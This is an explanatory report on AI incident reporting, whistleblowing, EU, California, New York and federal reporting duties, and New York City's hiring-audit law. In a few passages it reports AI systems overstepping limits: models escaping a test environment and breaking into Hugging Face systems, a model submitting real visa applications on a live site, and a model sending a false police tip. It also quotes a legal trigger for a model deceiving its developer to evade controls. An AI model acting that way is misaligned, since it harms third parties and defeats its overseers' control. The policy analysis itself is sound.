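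Auditors can seldom go to court over the harm itself, because it happened to somebody else. They can sue over a broken contract, but that does nothing for the people who were harmed. Auditors usually supply those people with evidence for their own case, so an auditor who expects a dispute should keep dated copies of the tests and of every warning to the auditee. Courts are slow, but a judge can order an agency to pay, which none of the other steps guarantees.

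### What financial auditors have to do

Since 1995, Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act has specified what a listed company's financial auditor must do on finding signs of an illegal act.

The auditor first works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows. The auditor formally reports to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the failure is serious enough to change the auditor's opinion or make the auditor resign. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, and to send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy,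 it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns.

So the regulator should hear within about two business days of the formal report, even if the company stays silent. The law also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in these reports, and the SEC can fine those who wilfully fail to make them. The process is weaker before the formal report, because those early stages have no fixed deadline and an auditor who wants to keep the client has room to decide that management's response was adequate. Reports to the SEC under this rule have been rare, perhaps because companies fix problems once the auditor threatens to report, or because auditors avoid reaching the conclusion that would require them to report.

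Applying the rule to AI would require some changes, most importantly to the threshold. Suppose the invented agency pays €600 a month on each of its 40,000 claims for a year, or €288 million in total. The €432,000 it wrongly withheld is 0.15% of that, far too little to be material in the accounts. An AI rule would have to base materiality on the effects on people, such as the number who lose essential income or a large gap in error rates between groups.

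The trigger for escalation would also have to be wider than illegality. An AI auditor may find serious harm without knowing whether it breaks a law, and lawyers could dispute the question for a long time. "Serious harm that is continuing and that the auditee has declined to stop" is vaguer, but an auditor can observe it.

AI auditing also lacks the institutions that support escalation in financial auditing. Listed companies must have their accounts audited, so one that dismisses its auditor has to find another and explain the change, whereas an agency under no duty to have its model audited can cancel the audit. AI auditors have no equivalent of the SEC to receive their reports, no general immunity for making them, and no licence to lose if they fail to report. Without these, a legal duty to escalate would mostly deter careful auditors from taking the work. Finally, Section 10A sends information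 to directors and then to the government, but does not require anyone to tell the victims. For AI, the same notice should start a deadline for telling the people affected.

### Routes for staff

The person who knows most is often an employee. For example, a caseworker at the invented agency may know why colleagues approve suspensions so quickly, even though the files don't record the reason.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive gives workers three ways to report. They can use an internal channel, which organisations with at least 50 workers generally have to provide. They can go to an outside authority without trying the internal channel first. They can also go public, but they are protected mainly when earlier reports brought no proper action in time, when the public faces an imminent danger, or when going to an authority looks unsafe or useless. Whoever receives an internal report must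 acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The employer may not retaliate, and if it dismisses the worker afterwards, it has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

If the caseworker waited three months, the model would wrongly suspend about 90 more claims in that time. The agency should therefore put staff reports through the same escalation process as everyone else's, with the staff member's name removed.

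The directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors and their staff, so it can cover a paid auditor, but it doesn't cover claimants. It also applies only to certain areas of EU law. Data protection is one, and the EU's AI Act adds breaches of the Act itself. A suspension that is merely careless may fall outside all of these areas, unless national law extends the protection.

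One set of recommendations on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, called for the EU's AI Office to have its own whistleblower channel, with anonymous communication and set response times. The Commission opened a confidential reporting tool for the Office in November 2025. The tool is most useful to people inside the companies that build large models, because the Office supervises those companies. A caseworker would do better to report to a national authority. California's protections are narrower still. They cover certain safety staff at developers of the most powerful models who report catastrophic risks, which would not include a few hundred stopped benefit payments.

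Before reporting, the caseworker should ask a union or a lawyer which evidence she may keep. Dated notes of what she saw are usually safer than copies of claimants' files, because keeping copies could breach data protection law and give the agency a reason to discipline her. She can write down the file numbers so that the authority can demand the files itself.

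## Legal duties to report and rights to complain

The law that covers a model determines what an authority can do with a caseworker's file numbers. As of December 2026, the EU has two sets of rules on reporting harm from AI, and California and New York have one each. The US federal government has also made demands, but they are not based on a statute.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: largest general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | US federal government |
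|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider | Provider | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model | AI developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | The same as California's | Incidents involving their models |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for some large-scale harm | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Immediately" |
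| Who receives it | National authority, sometimes the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state agency | Federal officials |
| Must anyone independent investigate? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Can affected people start the process? | They can complain about a breach of the AI Act | They can complain about a breach of the AI Act | Not over an ordinary decision | Not over an ordinary decision | No |

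Only the first column could cover the invented benefits agency, and most of it doesn't apply there yet.

### What the EU counts as serious

Under the EU's AI Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes in its guide to the definition:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
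- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The rights category is the most likely to cover a benefits model, a hiring filter or a credit score. It is broader than the others in one respect, because the breach does not have to be "serious". But the obligation breached has to come from EU law, and benefit rules are mostly national, so wrongly stopping one payment may break only national law.

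The legal position could be different for a pattern of wrongful suspensions than for a single one. EU rules against ethnic discrimination cover social security, and the invented agency wrongly suspends 3% of claims from people whose first language is not English, compared with 0.375% of claims from native English speakers. Language is not a protected characteristic in those rules, so a lawyer would have to show that the gap puts particular ethnic groups at a disadvantage. The claimant knows only about her own suspension, and if anything here is reportable, the evidence is in the agency's file review.

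According to the law firm Hunton, the European Commission's draft guidance includes misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy among its examples of an incident or malfunction. That makes it harder for the supplier to argue that a model working as specified hasn't malfunctioned.

The Act required the European Commission to issue that guidance by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until November 7. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one, though anyone about to file a report should check.

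### How an EU report works

The provider, meaning whoever developed the system or put it into service under its own name, has to report. The provider can be a public body, so a city that builds its own welfare model, as Amsterdam did, would have to report on itself.

*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report the incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks products on the EU market) in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach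 that harms people in several EU countries.

Suppose the invented agency's reviewers finish on June 1, and their figures make a breach of discrimination law look likely. The supplier would have to report it by June 16 at the latest, though its first report can be incomplete.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule helps anyone who needs the version of the model that made a particular decision. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, if the report concerns those rights.

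Under this article, providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and makers of AI medical devices, have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

So the provider writes the first account of its own failure. The authority can investigate for itself, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy think tank GovAI, points out that EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. Article 73 also does not require anyone to notify the people harmed.

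### What the 2026 postponement changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the three sections that define high-risk systems, set requirements for them, and give providers and deployers most of their duties. These sections now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems.

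The articles on incident reports, complaints, explanations and whistleblowers were not postponed and have applied since August 2, 2026, though their practical effect is less certain.

| What the Act provides | Postponed? | Position for a benefits model today |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reports serious incidents (Article 73) | No | Doubtful |
| Deployer reports incidents it finds, and tells people that a high-risk system is involved (Article 26) | To December 2, 2027 | No duty yet |
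| Deployer assesses the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | To December 2, 2027 | No duty yet |
| Anyone may complain about a breach (Article 85) | No | Available, but there are few rules to breach |
| Right to an explanation of a decision (Article 86) | No | Doubtful |
| Protection for whistleblowers (Article 87) | No | Covers breaches of rules already in force |

The doubt arises because Article 73 binds "providers of high-risk AI systems", and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A supplier could argue that no benefits model is legally high-risk before December 2027. But the Parliament and Council named the sections they were postponing and did not include Article 73, though they could easily have done so. The supplier probably has the better argument. A cautious supplier would still report, since missing a required report would be much worse for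 it than filing an unnecessary one.

The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use when the new rules start only if their design changes significantly afterward. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design doesn't change. At 360 wrongful suspensions a year, the invented agency's model could make about 1,300 more before then if nobody redesigns it.

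The postponement of Article 26 may matter most to claimants. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require the agency to tell them that a model was involved, or to tell the supplier when something goes wrong. The supplier could then truthfully say that it was never aware of an incident.

### Complaining and asking for an explanation

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has breached the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be the person harmed, so a charity adviser or an auditor can file a complaint. *Section 4*, an online guide to this part of the Act, describes these complaints as the most likely source of scrutiny that doesn't begin with a regulator.

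But the authority has few duties to the complainant. According to the text reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*, it must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance. Article 85 sets no deadline for an answer and gives the complainant no right to a remedy. Since the 2026 amendment, national authorities have had a right to an answer from the AI Office. When one asks the Office to look into a suspected breach, the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. The Office can also act on a complaint from the public, but it has no deadline for answering one.

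A complaint also has to allege a breach of the AI Act, so it is not enough to say that a model stopped someone's payments by mistake. Until the high-risk rules apply, a complaint about a benefits model would mostly have to argue that the model falls under one of the Act's bans, such as the ban on social scoring.

Article 86 would be more useful to a claimant. It lets her ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must have based the decision on the system's output, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The claimant must also think it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Steptoe lists the exceptions, which include restrictions under EU or national law.

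The woman who entered one week's pay in a box for monthly income would probably see the mistake at once if she got a good explanation. It would include the two figures the model compared (the €210 she declared and about €900 a month on her tax record), her claim's score of 78, and the score of 70 at which the agency suspends claims. An explanation that "an automated tool assisted our assessment" would not help her find the mistake. Article 86 also has no deadline, and she can't use it if she doesn't know about the model.

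From December 2027, public bodies and some other deployers will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment has to cover their plans for when something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until January 15, 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Groups that represent claimants could ask the Commission to add a question about which people are least likely to complain.

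### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had a separate duty to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. They have their own reporting template, and filing it does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

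The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but OpenAI and several other developers have signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which does. Signatories promise a first report within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and 15 days of most other serious harm. The five-day limit has no equivalent in Article 73.

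If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, its incident reports go to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. The 2026 amendment gave the Office stronger powers over companies that build systems on their own models. It can inspect their premises, appoint independent experts and auditors, order them to preserve data, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. The Office does not have to use these powers, so an incident can still pass without outside investigation. The powers also do not cover a public agency that only uses such a system. National authorities supervise the agency, so a claimant should complain to them.

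### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. It has four triggers, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full. In short, a critical safety incident is one of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
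- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The deception trigger is unusual because it doesn't require harm. Developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the risk of death or serious physical injury is imminent, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

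Members of the public can use the same reporting mechanism, but only for critical safety incidents. Leaving 360 households without income would not count as one, even if the invented agency were in Sacramento and used a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version defined a safety incident using thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

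Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the New York law for defining its scope by computing power and money. They argue that an AI agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. In 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that downloadable AI models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a downloadable model may never learn of an incident, because the model runs on somebody else's machines. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover every company that builds or uses a model. An agency running a downloaded model would then have to report incidents that its supplier cannot see.

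### Federal demands and promises

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the federal government's quick response to an AI incident. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing the process.

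The next day, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices for developers of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so compromises the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause. Near misses are defined separately and can be reported too. The practices also call for companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, and strengthen their controls before restarting it.

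On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These will be second-party auditors, since the companies will choose and presumably pay them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could require auditors to read complaints from the public, but the stated purpose is to check controls inside the companies.

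Congress has not passed a law making these steps legal duties, so the federal government has the weakest means of enforcement in the table, although its definition of an incident is the broadest.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, during an in-house cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into some systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and notified the EU's AI Office. According to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

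The breach does not meet California's triggers for stolen weights or loss of control because it compromised computers and caused no known injury, and the damage was far below a catastrophe. Under the remaining trigger, deception, a prosecutor could argue that models that break out of a test have subverted their developer's controls, but would also have to prove deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York copied the definition, so the same breach would probably fall below its threshold too.

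Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach. Herbosch considers it reportable, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. Open questions include whether damage to a company's servers amounts to "serious harm to property" and how far duties for models on the EU market extend to a developer's internal tests. OpenAI's promise under the Code of Practice to report serious cybersecurity breaches may be a better explanation for its report than the Act.

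The federal definition fits the breach best because the agents took significant actions that nobody had asked for and crossed the boundary of their test. The breach therefore looks like a control incident, regardless of how much it harmed Hugging Face.

GovAI describes the investigations that followed as limited and voluntary. They produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. The Commission is still collecting basic facts. Uuk reports that by late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. That it had to ask for the number of incidents suggests it was not receiving complete reports.

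The breach fell below one threshold and experts disagreed about another, even though it had a well-resourced victim, worldwide publicity and a developer willing to report it, all of which a wrongly suspended claimant lacks.

### Narrow triggers or broad ones

One argument for narrow reporting triggers is workload, because someone has to read every report and too many trivial ones can hide the few that matter. Another is fairness, because a company that can be fined for not reporting should be able to tell what it has to report. Narrow duties are also easier to pass into law, and voluntary channels can collect the reports that the law doesn't require.

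Supporters of broad triggers reply that a law limited to disasters produces very little information until one happens. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would settle the uncertainty over cases like Hugging Face. And harms such as wrongful suspensions are serious mainly because there are so many of them.

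A narrow reporting trigger isn't necessarily a clear one, though both sides tend to treat the two as the same. The EU's rights trigger is fairly narrow but unclear, because a provider must decide whether it has broken the law before it knows whether to report. The federal control incident is broad, yet an engineer with the logs can usually recognise one. A trigger based on a number can be both broad and clear. The example of the invented agency illustrates the difference between narrowness and clarity.

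| Trigger | Reports from the agency in a year | What the authority would learn |
|---|---|---|
| California's critical safety incident | 0 | Nothing |
| Every complaint about a suspension | 60 | Four-fifths of the complaints come from English speakers |
| One group's suspension rate is at least twice another's | 1 | The rates are 10% and 3.75% |

If a country had 200 such agencies, reporting every complaint would produce 12,000 reports a year. At an hour each, they would occupy about seven full-time officials, who would mostly read about the group that the model treats better. The rate trigger would produce at most 200 reports and would not depend on anyone complaining. But agencies would have to record which relevant groups people belong to, which raises privacy problems for ethnicity or disability. A gap in rates also does not prove that any decision was wrong, though it gives an authority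 a good reason to order a file review.

The best trigger for reporting therefore depends on the system. For an AI agent that can break into a company's servers, near misses are worth reporting individually, because there are few of them and the next could be much worse. For a model that makes thousands of similar decisions, the law should require reporting of rates by group, plus individual reports of the most serious harm.

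A broader duty to report also gives companies more reason to fear that their reports will be used against them. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly, and setting rules on which data developers must keep.

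No trigger for a reporting duty helps if nobody knows an AI system was involved. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. A deadline running from discovery would have made little difference, as with the Australian Medicare breach. GovAI also recommends making it easier to trace an AI agent's actions to their source, which might have let the police report the incident themselves.

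### What a claimant can use now

Older laws give a claimant in the EU better options. She can appeal against the suspension under national benefits law, which can get her money back. She can also use data protection law to request the information the agency holds about her, and the agency must normally respond within a month. If the decision was fully automated, the response must include meaningful information about the logic behind it. An approval 40 seconds after a caseworker opened the file is weak evidence of human judgement, even if the agency says the caseworker made the decision.

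If the agency refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority, and she can go to court if she has heard nothing about her complaint after three months. An equality body may be interested if other people in her language group have had the same problem. She loses nothing by also complaining under the AI Act, and that complaint identifies the model to the regulator that will later supervise it.

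In the United States, a claimant's strongest protection comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. This applies whether a clerk or a computer chose the case. Most newer AI rules protect individuals much less, and those that cover ordinary decisions are often limited to one field. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, covers only hiring and promotion.

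In either place, she should file the appeal first, because the time limit is often only a few weeks and complaining to a regulator does not usually extend it.

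## New York City's hiring law in practice

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144* has required employers to audit some of their hiring software for bias. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Two groups of researchers and the state's auditors have since examined the results, so there is more evidence about this law than about most AI rules.

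### What employers have to do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement when screening people for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and reads that phrase narrowly. The law therefore applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

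If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 35% for the score, 35% for the interview and 30% for the test, the law no longer applies, even though the same software is scoring the same applicants. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

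An employer that uses a covered tool must have had it audited for bias within the past year. It must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including how many applicants were in each group and how many the auditor could not assign to a group. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

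The auditor has to be independent, and the official guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), defines independence fairly strictly. Auditors cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build or use the tool. They are still paid contractors, which makes them second-party auditors. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

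An employer can put the notice to candidates on a general careers page without mentioning any particular job, so someone who applies through a link on another site may never see it. A candidate can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because the candidate has a disability.

Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

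### Calculating the impact ratio

The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio. For a tool that advances or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

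US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, and if one fewer had advanced, it would have been 0.78. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might well be breaking others.

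Now suppose 20 more people applied without stating their sex. The employer must publish the number, but the auditor leaves those people out of the ratio, and the city forbids auditors to guess who they were. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), show how much this can matter. They assign all the missing applicants to one group, assume first that none of them advanced and then that all did, and leave the other groups' rates alone:

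lowest rate = advanced ÷ (applied + missing)

highest rate = (advanced + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

| Who the 20 missing applicants were | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio (men's rate = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women, none advanced | 40/120 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Half women, none of those women advanced | 40/110 = 0.36 | 0.73 |
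| All women, all advanced | 60/120 = 0.50 | 1.00 |

The true ratio could therefore be 0.67 even though the published one is 0.8. The extreme cases are unlikely, and an auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the 20 advanced, but the law doesn't require this.

A different problem affects tools that score people instead of advancing or rejecting them. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, but employers rarely hire from the whole top half. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 men and four women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the required calculation would not show this disparity.

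### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACLU, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers and vendors had published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The city has no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results would have been lost unless someone had saved them.

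The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report says over 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, and such software often includes automated screening. The gap between these figures doesn't show what share of the companies broke the law, because some may not use their software in a way the law covers, and the researchers probably missed some audits.

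In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios appeared when auditors compared applicants by race, or by race and sex together, but not when they compared men with women overall. Missing data made even the higher ratios hard to trust. Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Where auditors reported how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That falls to 28% if those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, which is more realistic but still assumes the worst about who advanced.

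An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could be 19 people in a pool of 1,000 applicants. Under this rule, auditors often left out Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives.

Some audits had little connection with real applicants. Auditors may use "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and the city has set no standards for it. At least one auditor used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will be about the same for every group however the real tool behaves, so that audit was very unlikely to find bias. Employers may also pool their data, which gives an auditor more cases but can hide what happens at any one company. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies probably published results from the same underlying analyses of HireVue's tools. If so, a JetBlue applicant can't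 tell how much of the company's report concerns JetBlue.

This is strong evidence about the quality of the published audits, but it can't show how employers that published nothing treat their applicants, or whether any particular applicant lost a job unfairly.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers for the study *Null Compliance*. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

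The study explicitly rejects the conclusion that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such tools, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. It might also have done the audit, disliked the result and not published it. The study calls this situation "null compliance." An outsider can't tell which explanation applies, so the study can report how many employers visibly complied but not how many broke the law.

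The students' audits looked better than the later collection. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the earlier study's 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. Their own finding that 53% of audits had a ratio below 0.8 is not directly comparable, because it is a share of audits rather than of ratios. The remaining 4% of the earlier study's ratios is about 15, enough for every report to contain at least one. *Null Compliance* suggests that the good results may be explained by employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them, since those with bad results have the most to gain from deciding that it doesn't.

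### Questions the audit never asks

The required audit is a calculation about groups. An auditor can complete it lawfully without speaking to a single applicant, and the law doesn't require the auditor to find out

- whether the people the tool rejected could have done the job
- how it treats older, disabled or pregnant applicants
- whether candidates received the notice and understood it
- whether anyone complained to the employer, or had a way to
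- what the employer did about a low ratio.

A blind applicant whose screen reader doesn't work with a timed online test may run out of time, get a low score and hear nothing more. The audit counts her only by race and sex, so if women as a group did well, it won't show the problem, and neither will next year's. Asking the employer about complaints and requests for help might uncover it. Auditors are free to ask because the law sets only a minimum, but nearly all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read kept to the categories the law requires.

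### Two complaints in two years

The law depends on complaints to the city to catch what employers don't disclose. On December 2, 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

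The state's auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the city department that enforces the law. There were only 12 calls, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance site RiskTemplate. Operators sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer. With so few calls, the true failure rate could be between about 43% and 95%, but even 43% would be bad for a line meant to take the public's complaints.

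Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that most of the audit's test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools, so the department could not have counted them later. The department's website also gave no clear instructions for making such complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which has a commercial interest in the law because it produces audit reports, including a fifth of those in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Still, their description of the failures matches DLA Piper's.

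The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Lawyers might dispute some of the potential violations. But the list consisted of companies whose audits researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had already found, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing, where the worst problems may be.

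### Why so few complaints are poor evidence of little harm

In June 2025 the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) also acknowledged that the department might struggle because it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department replied to the Comptroller's audit that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

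But a candidate can't report a tool she doesn't know about, and she would learn about it from the notice. An employer that illegally fails to give notice therefore keeps the people most likely to complain from finding out about the violation. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann describes how little these candidates are told: "you get a rejection, or you don't hear anything at all".

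The city's guidance says a candidate who suspects a problem should include the name and type of the tool in her complaint, but the law doesn't require the notice to include the tool's name. She can look for the name in the published audit summary, but the employer may not have posted one, and the missing summary might be what she wants to report.

A hypothetical example shows how sharply these obstacles can reduce complaints. Suppose employers unlawfully screen 10,000 applicants without notice. If 2% of the applicants suspect that a tool was used and know the law exists, and 5% of those 200 people call 311, there are ten calls. If three-quarters of the calls are misrouted, two or three reach the department. The department might receive just as few complaints if nearly every employer obeyed the law.

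The number of complaints would be weak evidence of discrimination even if everyone reported. DCWP handles complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices, and refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The two complaints therefore measure reported breaches of the paperwork rules, not how often a tool harmed people.

A better approach would be for the department to survey a few hundred people who recently applied to large employers in the city about whether they saw a notice, then ask a random sample of those employers which tools they use. That would cost far less than fully investigating every employer.

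### What the city promised and what changed in 2026

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, staff training, proper complaint tracking, help from the technology office, and closer checks of the annual audits, with interviews and demonstrations of the tools where needed. These changes would improve how the department handles the complaints it receives.

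According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency declined to study why there were so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations that the state's auditors had found. It cited limited resources, which is a fair point given that it got no extra money, but this work would have tested its claim that non-compliance was not widespread.

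Sources disagree about whether the department can act without a complaint. *Null Compliance* describes enforcement as dependent on complaints, with no power to look for violations. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department may act without a complaint but rarely does. The text of the law favours the auditors' reading, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation and never mentions complaints.

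The department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The department's priorities include automated decisions, pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine gave a speech shortly before a council hearing in October, setting out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The extra money and staff could matter more for Local Law 144 than any of the promises, because the department's main excuse was a lack of resources. But budgets and speeches are weak evidence that enforcement has improved, and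 repeating the 12 test calls would be an easy way to check.

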